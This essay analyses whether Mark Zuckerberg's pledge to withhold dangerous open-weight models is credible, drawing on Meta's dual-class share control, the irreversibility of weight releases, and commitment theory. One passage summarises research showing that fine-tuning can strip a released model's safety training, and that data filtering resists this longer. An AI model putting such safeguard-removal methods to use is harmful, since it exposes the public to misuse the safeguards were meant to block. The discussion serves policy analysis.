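# The Credibility of Mark Zuckerberg's Promise to Stop Open Release of Dangerous AI Models

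## Who controls Meta, and why a weights release cannot be undone

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also builds large AI models and has published several of them in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder, chairman and chief executive, has said that Meta would not publish a model this way if its capabilities made that irresponsible. How far outsiders can rely on him depends largely on two facts. He holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can change the policies that are supposed to hold him to his word. Meta also cannot get a model back once people have downloaded it.

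### Two classes of shares

Meta has two classes of voting stock. Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. On April 1, Zuckerberg held 99.8% of Class B shares and 60.8% of all votes, according to Meta's *Schedule 14A Information* (2026), the proxy statement for its annual meeting in May.

Meta's roughly 2,196 million Class A shares and 342 million Class B shares carry about 5,620 million votes in total. Zuckerberg's Class B shares carry 3,418 million of those votes but make up only about 13.5% of the company. The largest outside holder in the proxy statement, the asset manager BlackRock, had 2.8% of the votes. Zuckerberg is therefore a controlling founder, meaning that his shares carry enough votes to elect the board and decide most shareholder votes alone.

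His share of the votes changes slightly from month to month and was about 60.6% in October (Gerut, 2026, *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California*). It falls when Meta issues Class A stock to pay employees or raise money, and rises when Meta buys stock back. Buybacks helped raise it from 53.7% in 2013. He cannot transfer the ten votes each Class B share carries to a buyer, because the share becomes a Class A share when he sells it. Even so, on the April figures he could sell almost a third of his Class B shares and keep half the votes while owning about 9% of the company.

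Those votes let Zuckerberg elect all twelve directors, who stand for election every year. Under Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, the board appoints the chief executive and the chair, so only directors he can decline to re-elect could dismiss him from either job. Nasdaq classes Meta as a "controlled company" and excuses it from the usual rule that most directors be independent. Meta follows the rule voluntarily and counts every director except Zuckerberg as independent.

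Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) shows that a shareholder proposal to move to one vote per share lost at the May meeting, with about 1,313 million votes for and 3,648 million against. Zuckerberg's block must have been among the votes against, since it is far larger than the whole vote in favour. Without it, roughly 85% of the remaining votes supported the change. Other shareholders also withheld about 859 million votes from John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, and gave him about 691 million, but he kept his seat. Outsiders have to subtract Zuckerberg's votes themselves because a proposal that Meta publish results by share class failed at the same meeting.

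Zuckerberg's votes do not explain the defeat of every shareholder proposal. One that asked for a report on how Meta oversees the data used in its AI won only about a third of the votes outside his block, so it would have failed under equal voting too. Other shareholders might dislike his control without wanting to restrain Meta's AI work.

Zuckerberg can secure shareholder approval without a meeting. On October 20, 2026, companies through which he holds his shares signed a written consent approving a change to Meta's charter, the document that sets out the company's basic structure. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to other shareholders, reports that those companies held 56.1% of the votes, which was all the shareholder approval the change required. The change would create a third class of stock, Class C, with no votes. Meta could then raise money and pay employees with Class C shares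 without reducing Zuckerberg's majority, and he could sell some of his own without giving up votes.

A safety policy is much less binding than a charter, and shareholders don't have to approve it or any change to it. In its April proxy statement, Meta cautioned that its published statements about its objectives may change at any time and may include aspirational goals that are "not intended to be promises or guarantees".

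### What the votes do not give him

Zuckerberg controls the votes, but as a director and officer he owes Meta's shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in good faith and in what he reasonably believes to be their best interests. However, Meta also warns investors, in a disclosure reprinted in TipRanks' *Risk factors*, that as a shareholder, even a controlling one, he may vote his shares in his own interests.

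These duties vary by state of incorporation, and Meta is still incorporated in Delaware. Reuters' *Meta in talks to reincorporate in Texas or another state, exit Delaware* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company was discussing a move. But Meta named Delaware as its state of incorporation in its May 2026 filing, and it made the October charter change under Delaware's corporation law.

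The board had to adopt that change before Zuckerberg's companies could approve it, and a committee of three directors bargained with him for months. In August he first asked for 20 Class C shares for every existing share, plus a pay package, according to Dina (2026), in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*. The committee called the request excessive, and the resulting plan gave every shareholder one Class C share for each share held. On October 27 a group of investors sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes. They allege that Zuckerberg bullied the committee and breached his duties as controlling shareholder. In November Meta put the new share structure on hold, according to dpa-AFX's *Meta legt neue Aktienstruktur auf Eis* (2026). A trial is due in April 2027, according to Scott (2026), in *April Delaware Trial Will Decide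 Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power*.

So a lawsuit can slow Zuckerberg down, at least where shareholders' own money and votes are at stake, but it can take a very long time. The *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) concerns a suit in which shareholders accused Meta's directors and officers of failing to make the company comply with a 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The defendants agreed to settle for $190 million in November 2025, thirteen years after the order, and the court made no findings on the facts. Such a payment can compensate a company for a past failure of oversight, but it could not undo the release of model weights that people had already copied.

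### What a weights release is

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output is good. To answer a question, a computer converts the words into numbers, runs them through a long series of calculations with the weights, and converts the result back into words. The weights contain everything the model has learned, so anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

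Most people use a model through an app, or through a programming interface that lets other software send it requests over the internet. Either way, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and those computers process every request. So the developer can screen requests, close the accounts of people who misuse the model, fix a fault for everyone overnight, or shut the model down.

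In an open-weight release, the developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced such a release in October. The model has 816 billion parameters and fits on two high-end Apple desktop computers. On the first day, people could download it from four sites, none of them Meta's, or use it through seven outside companies running copies on their own machines.

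Meta has often called such releases "open source", but open-source software comes with its source code and with permission to use it for any purpose. A model's weights can be public while the data and code that produced them stay private, and the licence may restrict their use. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists the conditions on Meta's October model. For example, users must accept an acceptable use policy, and a company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence from Meta. Lambert adds that the licence is unproven in court, and expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. A licence lets Meta sue violators if it can find them, but it does not stop the model from running.

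### Why nobody can take a release back

Suppose that a month after a release, Meta discovers that the model gives real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. Meta can delete its own copy, ask download sites to remove theirs, and ask outside hosts to stop serving the model. Most of the hosts would probably agree. But this does not affect the copies people have already saved, which work as well as the original and need no connection to Meta. Meta may not know who has them, and anyone with a copy can put it back online under another name.

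A patch cannot undo a release either. Meta can publish a corrected version, and conscientious users will switch to it, but the people Meta is worried about have a reason to keep the old one.

A developer that runs its own model can add guardrails, such as a second program that checks requests and answers, but these are not part of the weights it releases. The weights do carry the model's trained behaviour, including its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so Meta gave its October model extra safety training. The model card, a technical description published alongside the weights and quoted by Lambert, nonetheless recommends further guardrails, which users can choose whether to add.

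Further training can also change a model's trained behaviour, because it alters the same weights that hold the refusals. Developers want users to do some of this, and Meta pointed users to tools for tuning the model to their own purposes, but someone can also train the safeguards out. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) noted that existing ways of training safeguards into a model had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining, each step being one small adjustment of the weights. The researchers had better results when they left material about biological threats out of the training data from the start. Those models held out for up to 10,000 steps, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Meta cannot repair either kind of protection in a copy it does not hold.

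Releasing a dangerous model is therefore a much worse mistake than withholding a harmless one, because people lose the use of a withheld model only until Meta publishes it, while no later decision can undo a release. Whoever approves a release also has to predict what strangers will do with the file for years afterwards, including training it further and connecting it to tools that do not exist yet.

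How much a wrong release would matter depends on which models are already public. Lambert ranks Meta's October model behind two Chinese open-weight models released over the summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. A malicious user who could already download those gained little from a weaker one, at least in general ability. The permanence of a release matters most when a model can do something dangerous that no public model can, which is the case Zuckerberg's promise is meant for. Permanence also benefits hospitals and universities that build on open weights, because they know Meta cannot later raise the price or take the model away.

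Mark Zuckerberg has the final say over whether Meta publishes a model's weights. Meta's board recently gained a role in some releases, but he can replace its members at the next annual meeting. He has said that he will hold back a model that is too dangerous to publish. If he died, his shares would pass to people or entities he has designated, and they have not made that promise. If he misjudges a model or changes his mind, a single release could make a dangerous model permanently available, so others need a reason to believe that he will keep his word.

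## What Zuckerberg said, and what kind of promise it is

In a podcast interview in April 2024, Zuckerberg gave his clearest account of when he would hold back a model's weights. He has discussed the subject several times since, each time stating the condition more vaguely or leaving it out.

### What he said in 2024

In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta was trying to build general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks, and would "open source it responsibly", VentureBeat reported. Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI* quotes a looser remark, that Meta would generally lean towards open source as long as this made sense and was "the safe and responsible thing to do".

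He was more specific in April in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that came out the day Meta released its first Llama 3 models. "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do," he said. He was strongly inclined to publish because he thought this helped outside developers and Meta. But he could imagine "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of". If that happens, he said, and "we feel like it's not responsible to open source it, then we won't". He added that nobody should be dogmatic about this and that the question needed a fresh look with each release.

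Patel asked Zuckerberg what sort of change he had in mind, and Zuckerberg did not name one. He said that any product can behave badly, and that this is acceptable as long as Meta can mitigate it. The question for him was "what things would we not be able to mitigate after it shows that". He compared this to social media, where Meta had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to detect it. He expected a similar list for AI models eventually, but thought it was too hard to write one in advance.

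Patel objected that users of an open-weight model can train its safeguards out. He imagined a model that could look at a Petri dish and explain why someone's smallpox sample had failed to grow, and asked how Meta could mitigate that. Zuckerberg replied, "That's true," and accepted that people acting in bad faith would try.

This was a large concession. If a safeguard that users can remove does not count as mitigation, then he should already withhold any model with that kind of biological skill. Zuckerberg did not draw that conclusion, and turned to the danger of one government or company having much stronger AI than everyone else, which he said worried him more. When Patel came back to biological weapons, Zuckerberg agreed that they might not work like computer security, where a defender with better AI can usually hold off an attacker. He said that developers could leave certain knowledge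 out of a model's training, but that a sufficiently bad actor could still be a risk if nobody had AI that could counter him.

Patel also asked whether Meta would publish a model that had cost $10 billion to develop if tests showed it was completely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He might therefore keep even a safe model closed because publishing it would not help Meta, so a closed model is not in itself evidence that he is keeping his promise about dangerous ones.

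Near the end, Patel said he wished Meta had a written framework like those of other AI companies, naming the concrete results that would rule out an open release. He wanted this so that the company would be ready and "people have expectations around it". Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk, but said Meta was focusing on present harms such as fraud and violence. He expected these to remain the main problem for the next generation of models and perhaps the one after that. Meta later published a framework.

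In July 2024 Meta released a larger Llama model, and Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of open-source AI. According to TIME, he argued that openness reduces accidental harm because more people can inspect a model and find its faults. On deliberate misuse, he argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to keep criminals in check. He also doubted that closing models would keep them from China, because he thought most technology companies could not protect their weights from spies.

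Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that an attacker needs to get lucky only once while defenders have to succeed every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years. Zuckerberg had said in April that open release might be a risk in this same case. In the letter, he defended open release as generally safer and did not name any kind of model he would hold back.

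### What changed in 2025

A second interview with Patel, also titled *Mark Zuckerberg*, followed in April 2025, just after the first Llama 4 models came out. Zuckerberg did not mention any danger that would stop a release. He said Meta might have to reconsider its strategy for a commercial reason, if developers began avoiding Llama because of its licence. He also worried that other companies would stop publishing their models if Meta did. The security risks he described came from other countries' models, which might insert weaknesses into the code they write.

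His silence there is only weak evidence that he changed his mind, because Patel asked about licences, competitors and China this time and did not repeat the question about dangerous capabilities. Still, Zuckerberg described whether open-source AI could be safe and trustworthy as a question from an earlier debate, which Meta's teams had done much to answer.

Three months later he raised the subject himself in *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta memo dated July 30, 2025. He wrote that superintelligence, AI more capable than any human, was now in sight and would bring new safety concerns. He said Meta would need to be rigorous about reducing these risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

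Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less, and described the April 2024 remark as "wiggle room". When an analyst asked about it on an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg denied that much had changed, saying that Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, according to the transcript Meta (2025) published. He then gave two reasons for holding models back in future: some were becoming too large for most outsiders to run, so publishing them might be "primarily helping competitors", and superintelligence raised safety concerns that Meta had to take seriously.

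Both accounts are reasonable. Zuckerberg had told Patel that he had not committed to releasing everything, so the memo did not contradict him. But in 2024 he had described one condition with one result, while being careful is compatible with almost any decision. On the call he also gave a safety reason and a competitive reason together, so an observer could not tell which one had led Meta to keep a model closed.

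### The 2026 essay and interview

In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI lab, as a closed model. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). On August 10 he set out his views in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Meta published the 6,500-word essay on the day it launched Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models that can run on a laptop.

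He did not repeat the April 2024 condition in it. He acknowledged that releasing capable models carries risks, but argued that safety comes from a balance of power, in which as many people as possible have strong AI and can check one another. In hacking, for example, he thought widely available models would help people repair more systems than criminals could break. "The long term answer isn't to withhold capabilities," he wrote. For the near term, he proposed giving the government early access to unfinished models so that it could strengthen critical systems before a release.

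Zuckerberg was less sure about biological and chemical weapons. He called for extra humility because there are few historical precedents, but noted that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He wrote that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", the right response would be to "adjust our strategy to appropriately mitigate the risk". In the meantime, he said, AI companies should keep working to reduce these risks in their models, and governments should control dangerous materials and speed up the approval of new treatments.

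This is a different kind of condition from the one he gave in 2024, when Meta was to look at what a model could do before deciding whether to publish it. The signal is now an example of harm, which may appear only once people are using the model. Waiting for harm to appear works badly for open weights, because Meta cannot recall them and could only be more careful with the next model. On a more generous reading, "harmful examples" could include alarming test results or a near miss with another company's model, and the adjusted strategy could include withholding weights, but Zuckerberg did not write either of those things.

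The passage that seems furthest from the 2024 condition is about AI companies that withhold their models. Zuckerberg wrote that, for keeping AI under human control, "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading companies "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves", however much they justified it as responsible. The public can also use closed models such as Muse Spark, so he did not mean that every model should have open weights. In the same essay, he promised only to resume releasing "some" open-source models and wrote that Meta was giving its board a role in approving releases.

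Zuckerberg made this explicit in a September interview for the Sources podcast. The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* reports that he aimed the headline remark at companies that train more advanced models and do not release them at all. He said of Meta, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." He also doubted that billions of people would ever buy and set up a home computer to run their own AI agent, according to Sources' *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*. So the wide access he has in mind comes mostly through Meta's own products, and he could withhold the weights of a dangerous model without contradicting the essay.

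The essay does make it less likely that he would see a need to hold a model back. His 2024 condition depends on what Meta considers irresponsible, and he now puts much more weight on the dangers of restriction. He already feared concentrated power in 2024, but he also described a case in which he would hold a model back. Heath (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto* that he published the essay because Meta was close to having much stronger models and he wanted people to understand his values before those models arrived. The essay's omission of the 2024 condition is notable because these would be the first models for which it might really matter.

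### Prediction, intention, promise or rule

"Then we won't" can mean several things. Someone who says before a party, "I won't drive home if I've had too much," may be predicting from past habit, stating a plan, or making a promise to a worried friend.

A prediction is a claim about what will happen. If it turns out false, the speaker was mistaken but has not wronged anyone. A statement of intention describes what the speaker now plans to do. It is dishonest if he has no such plan, but he can change his mind later and owe people an explanation at most. A conditional promise creates an obligation to someone else. Once the condition is met, the speaker has to act, and only the person he promised can release him.

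A rule sets in advance what must happen and when. For open weights, the trigger is the condition under which Meta must withhold them. A driver with a rule, for example, stops at two drinks whether or not he feels drunk. Other people can check whether he followed the rule, although whoever has authority over a rule can usually change it.

Zuckerberg has made predictions, as when he told Patel in 2024, "For the foreseeable future I'm optimistic we will be able to" publish. His line in the essay about resuming open releases was a statement of intention, and Meta acted on it in October. Here is what his main statements offer by way of a trigger and an action:

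| Statement | Trigger for holding weights back | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| First Patel interview, April 2024 | A qualitative change in capability that "we feel" makes release irresponsible | Not publish the weights |
| Open-source letter, July 2024 | None | Promote open source as the industry standard |
| Second Patel interview, April 2025 | None based on danger | Keep publishing, and rethink if the licence drives developers away |
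| Superintelligence memo, July 2025 | New safety concerns as superintelligence approaches | Choose carefully what to publish |
| *The Future is for Everyone*, August 2026 | Harmful biological or chemical examples begin to emerge | Adjust its strategy |
| Sources interview, September 2026 | None | Publish some models and keep others closed |

Only the first statement has both a trigger and a definite action, so only it could be a conditional promise to withhold weights. None of the statements is a rule, because an outsider could not use any of them to work out which models Meta must keep closed.

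Even the first statement has a very subjective trigger. Zuckerberg did not define a qualitative change, and he told Patel in the same interview that he expected AI to improve progressively, with no single threshold. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, Meta may never reach a release where the change is obvious, even if the tenth model is far more dangerous than the first. The second half of the trigger is a feeling, and only Meta's leaders know whether they have it.

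It is also unclear whom he owes this promise to. He was talking to Patel and his audience, and the people a dangerous release would hurt may never have heard the interview. If he made the promise to the public as a whole, nobody has the authority to release him from it or the standing to insist on it. He set no end date. The words "at some point" suggest he meant future models as well as the Llama models he was discussing, so the condition would cover the Muse family too.

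### What a release would have to do to break it

The April 2024 statement, on its strongest reading, is a promise to the public that still stands. Zuckerberg made it on the record, to an interviewer who was pressing him about catastrophic misuse. In July 2025 he told investors that his thinking had not particularly changed. Leaving the condition out of the 2026 essay would not release him from the promise, because people cannot cancel a promise by no longer mentioning it.

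On this reading, Meta must examine each model before publishing it and withhold any it considers irresponsible to publish. It would break the promise by skipping the examination or by releasing a model that its decision-makers privately thought too dangerous. An honest mistake would not break the promise, even if it hurt many people, because the condition depends on what "we feel", not on what is true. It is also unclear who "we" are. If Meta's safety staff objected to a release and Zuckerberg overruled them, he could say that his own judgement was the one that counted.

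On the weakest reading of his words, Zuckerberg promised nothing. He stated the condition right after saying that he had not committed to releasing everything, so he may have been protecting his freedom to keep models closed rather than giving up his freedom to publish them. When Patel summed up the discussion by saying that it seemed reasonable to keep one's options open, Zuckerberg answered "Yeah". He also did not name a result that would stop a release, although Patel had explained that naming one would let people form expectations. On this reading, Meta could publish a model that seemed too dangerous by the standards of 2024 without breaking a promise. The release would show only that Zuckerberg had changed his mind or had never thought the model dangerous.

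The deflationary reading fits the conversation better, but it understates what Zuckerberg said. He told a large audience what he would do in a situation that frightened many of them, and he knew that some would find it reassuring. That is at least a statement of intention, and it deserves some weight if he was sincere. Discussing the August essay on PBS, the journalist Mike Isaac called Zuckerberg's public writing self-serving but thought that he believed his egalitarian argument. If he does, the statement is also less reassuring, because a man who really believes that spreading AI widely makes it safer will rarely feel that publishing a model is irresponsible.

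The model Meta published in October does not settle which reading is right. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that, by Meta's account, the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. If Meta's leaders believed that, they kept the promise on the strong reading, and on the deflationary reading they had no promise to keep. Meta has kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, cited both security and performance as reasons, so that decision does not settle the question either.

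If a leaked memo showed that Zuckerberg had published a model he thought too dangerous to publish, his decision would have been reckless on either reading, but it would have broken a promise to the public only on the strong reading, not on the deflationary one.

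## What makes a promise credible when the promiser can change the rules

People can make a promise sincerely and still break it, because keeping it may look much less attractive later. A credible commitment is a promise that others have reason to expect the promiser to keep even when breaking it would benefit the promiser. Economists and philosophers developed much of the theory by studying kings and governments, which, like a controlling founder, can change the rules meant to restrain them.

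### Why a sensible plan can fall apart

Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, and announces that it will not pay for dams or levees there. People would stay away if they believed this, but they can work out that once the houses exist, the government will prefer to protect them. So people build the houses, and the government builds the levees. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) uses this example to explain time inconsistency, which occurs when the best plan for its maker at the time of the announcement is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem, because the government would never have to choose between protecting houses and letting them flood.

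Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in every period, given past decisions and assuming that policymakers will choose the same way later. They prove with a two-period model that such a policy is usually worse than the best plan. The best plan takes into account that people in the first period act on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that chooses afresh in the second period ignores this effect, because people have already acted. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, the public would gain if anyone could copy it, but fewer people would invent drugs if they expected copying to be allowed.

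The government in these examples considers the whole future each time it chooses, and it need not be selfish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that it is easy to see why citizens complain when a despot is greedy or when they want different things from one another. Kydland and Prescott's surprising result was that the problem arises even when all households are identical. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics described it as a fundamental problem in many policy decisions, including those on taxes and monetary policy.

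Someone can doubt Zuckerberg's promise without thinking badly of him. When he said in 2024 that Meta would hold back a model it thought irresponsible to publish, he gave lawmakers a reason to see less need for a law and gave worried engineers a reason to work for him. By the time Meta has such a model, many of those people will have made their decisions. Zuckerberg will then have an expensive model, competitors to worry about and much less to gain from reassuring anyone. He would still bear some of the damage from a bad release, which may be enough to stop him, but the promise adds little unless breaking it would itself leave him worse off.

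### How people bind themselves

The economist Thomas Schelling had already described a remedy in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956). His example is a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He can say that he won't pay more, but the seller knows that he would. So he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who can see the bet has to believe him. The bet is a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that leaves someone worse off if they break a promise, or makes breaking it impossible.

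Schelling also noticed that the bet could fail if the seller found the third party and paid him a modest sum to release the buyer. To prevent this, the buyer could bet with so many people that negotiating with them all would be impractical. Delay can also make a limit binding. If a company's directors authorise an agent to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the agent cannot offer more in the meantime, even though the directors could eventually change his instructions.

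Schelling's house buyer binds himself to gain an advantage over the other party. A promise is meant to reassure the other party, who therefore needs a way to enforce it. Schelling wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow, because lenders would have no remedy if it kept their money. Zuckerberg's 2024 statement gives nobody a comparable way to hold him to it.

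Schelling argued that a commitment should also leave little room for judgement, because the people involved will look for a way out when the time comes. In 1950, for example, the American agency that distributed Marshall Plan aid said it would give more to countries with especially sound policies and less to others. It had not decided how much each country would otherwise get, so nobody could check afterwards whether it had rewarded or punished anyone. Zuckerberg's promise has a similar fault, because it depends on a "qualitative change" that he did not define.

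The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes had a more basic objection to self-binding. In *Of Civill Lawes*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argued that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws because he can repeal any that trouble him: "He that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." Hobbes also thought that the sovereign must choose who interprets the law, since a crafty interpreter could give it a meaning the sovereign never intended and so become the real lawmaker. But this power also lets the sovereign avoid a law without repealing it. In the same way, if a company's policy forbids releasing high-risk models and its founder picks the people who rate the risk, he can get the result he wants without changing the policy.

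Hobbes's argument is strongest when a ruler can repeal a rule freely. In practice, changing a rule usually takes a ruler or founder some time, money or goodwill. The amendment cost is how much of these the promiser must spend to change the rule instead of breaking it.

*Institutional commitments and democracy* (Sánchez-Cuenca, 1997) distinguishes what a rule requires from how firmly its maker is committed to keeping it. For instance, a government could write into the constitution that shops must close on Sundays. The rule would be hard to repeal, but it would restrict only shopkeepers. A constitutional ban on subsidies to state-owned firms would restrict the government itself. A company's policy on releasing its own models also restricts its maker, but no constitution protects the policy from repeal.

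### What an amendment cost does to a penalty

Suppose a founder has promised to withhold dangerous models, and his company now has one that meets the trigger. Let B be his gain from releasing it, and C the harm and lost reputation he will bear however he goes about it. If he breaks the rule, he faces a penalty F with probability q, so on average he expects to pay q times F, or qF. If he changes the rule first, he pays the amendment cost A instead. His choices are:

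- Withhold the model, for a net gain of zero.
- Break the rule and release it, for a net gain of B − C − qF.
- Change the rule and release it, for a net gain of B − C − A.

He will use whichever way out is cheaper. He therefore keeps the promise only if:

**B < C + the smaller of qF and A**

The numbers below are invented, and their units could be hundreds of millions of dollars. C is 4 and q is one half throughout.

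| Situation | B | qF | A | C plus the smaller of qF and A | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty, easy amendment | 10 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Changes the rule and releases |
| Penalty 50 times larger, easy amendment | 10 | 100 | 1 | 5 | Changes the rule and releases |
| Small penalty, hard amendment | 10 | 2 | 20 | 6 | Breaks the rule and releases |
| Large penalty, hard amendment | 10 | 100 | 20 | 24 | Withholds |
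| Large penalty, hard amendment, bigger gain | 30 | 100 | 20 | 24 | Changes the rule and releases |

Raising the penalty F from 4 to 200, as in the second row, has no effect because the founder can change the rule at a cost of 1 and avoid the penalty. With that amendment cost and an even chance of punishment, raising the penalty above 2 adds no deterrence. The third row shows that making the rule hard to amend is also not enough if the penalty for breaking it is small.

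In 1985, the United States Congress passed a law to balance the federal budget by 1991. The law required automatic spending cuts if the deficit was too large, but Congress could change the schedule and did so in 1987. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca blames accounting tricks and exemptions for important programmes as well as the ease of amending the law.

He concludes more generally that whatever makes a rule hard to undo also tends to make it hard to adopt. A legislature that needs a two-thirds majority to repeal a rule usually needed one to pass it. A controlling founder can partly escape this, because he can quickly sign a contract that he cannot leave without the other party's consent. If he instead adopts an internal policy, which he can repeal alone, outsiders have some reason to wonder how firmly he wants to be bound.

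In the model, the founder loses as much reputation by changing the rule as by breaking it, but a tidy amendment with a published explanation would probably look better, which would make amendment even more tempting. The model also treats him as someone who only adds up losses. If he cares a great deal about keeping his word, C is larger for him, though others cannot easily see by how much.

### How the English crown became able to borrow

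In 1617 King James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal and demanded that his lenders renew the loan. The crown later cut the rate to 8% and did not repay them until 1628. North and Weingast (1989) use this history in *Constitutions and Commitment* to explain why a rule affects people differently when a sovereign can easily revise it.

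A king has a reason to repay his debts, since he may want to borrow again, but this reason is weakest when he is desperate. A king who might lose a war, and his throne with it, cares little about the interest rate he will pay in ten years. North and Weingast add that medieval kings mostly honoured their debts until they found another source of money. For example, Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were lending on a larger scale.

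After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary, the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. The crown could no longer dismiss judges at will, and Parliament set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new long-term loans. Parliament represented wealthy people, including many of the government's lenders, so the king now needed permission to default from people who would lose money if he did. In the model, this sharply raised his amendment cost.

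Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on the government's long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to between 6% and 8% by the end of the decade, and to 3% by the 1730s. The government needed the money for war with France, but borrowing more would normally have pushed the rate up. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower. Lenders were not convinced immediately, since they were still charging 14% after the new rules had begun.

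Such a settlement also lasts because the people who could overturn it would rather keep it. One king had been executed and another deposed, so William had good reason to fear removal if he defied Parliament. Parliament also granted him enough tax revenue to fight France, which gave him less need to cheat his lenders.

Zuckerberg's position is closer to James I's than to William's, because Meta's other shareholders have no power over him like Parliament's over William. They may not want such power, since they could profit from a risky release. The people whom a dangerous model might hurt have no vote at Meta.

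### Hostages

Someone who is not constrained by a parliament can make a promise more believable by handing over something valuable that he will lose if he breaks his word. In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Williamson (1983) compared this to the old practice of exchanging hostages, and argued that businesses do something similar when they make investments that are useful only within one relationship.

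He gave a formal version in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), which the following example illustrates with invented numbers. A supplier must spend $10 on special equipment before it knows whether a buyer will take a product, which then costs $30 to make. The product could be worth anything from $0 to $100 to the buyer, with every value equally likely. If the buyer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50 to break even, because the buyer will cancel half the time. If the buyer agrees to forfeit $10 to the supplier for cancelling, a price of $40 is enough. The buyer then goes ahead whenever the product is worth more than the $30 it costs to make, which avoids wasteful cancellations.

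Giving a hostage can benefit the giver. A founder who put money or shares at risk might get more trust from regulators or find it easier to recruit safety researchers. But Williamson warned that a supplier holding a hostage might provoke a cancellation to keep it, or exaggerate how much it had spent on equipment. If a competitor received Zuckerberg's money whenever Meta released a forbidden model, it would have a reason to invent violations. A recipient that gains nothing from a breach would be safer.

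The hostage must also matter enough to the person who gives it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells the story of John Marshal, an English nobleman who gave King Stephen his son William as security for an agreement. Marshal broke the agreement and prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he had another son and the means to make more. Stephen could not bring himself to kill William. Friedman thinks Stephen overestimated how much Marshal valued his son. Stephen's threat was also weak because he did not want to carry it out.

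Both problems could weaken a penalty on Meta. Zuckerberg is so rich that a sum that would ruin most people might barely influence him. After a release, a regulator might hesitate to impose a penalty that would hurt Meta's employees and customers without recovering any copies of the model.

### Raising the price and removing the option

Penalties and hostages give the promiser a reason to keep a promise, but he can still break it and accept the loss. Other commitment devices take that choice away. Sánchez-Cuenca illustrates the difference with two examples. A man who wants to lose weight lets his boss cut his wages by 5% for every extra kilo, but he can still overeat if he wants the food badly enough. Hernán Cortés sank his ships in Mexico so that neither he nor his men could retreat, even if he came to regret the expedition.

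In the last row of the table, the founder's gain from release rises from 10 to 30, and a device that was strong enough before no longer stops him from releasing the model. This is a serious weakness for a promise about AI, because a more capable model may be both more dangerous and more valuable to release. A founder who has given up the ability to release a model cannot release it, however large the gain becomes.

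Written rules can never fully remove an option. Sánchez-Cuenca points out that Article 79 of Germany's constitution forbids changing certain basic articles, but argues that Germans could amend Article 79 itself. Physical and technical measures come closer. A company that destroys its only copy of a model cannot publish it, though it could train another. A company could instead divide control of the model file so that no single person can release it. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes the model less harmful if someone publishes it, but does not prevent publication.

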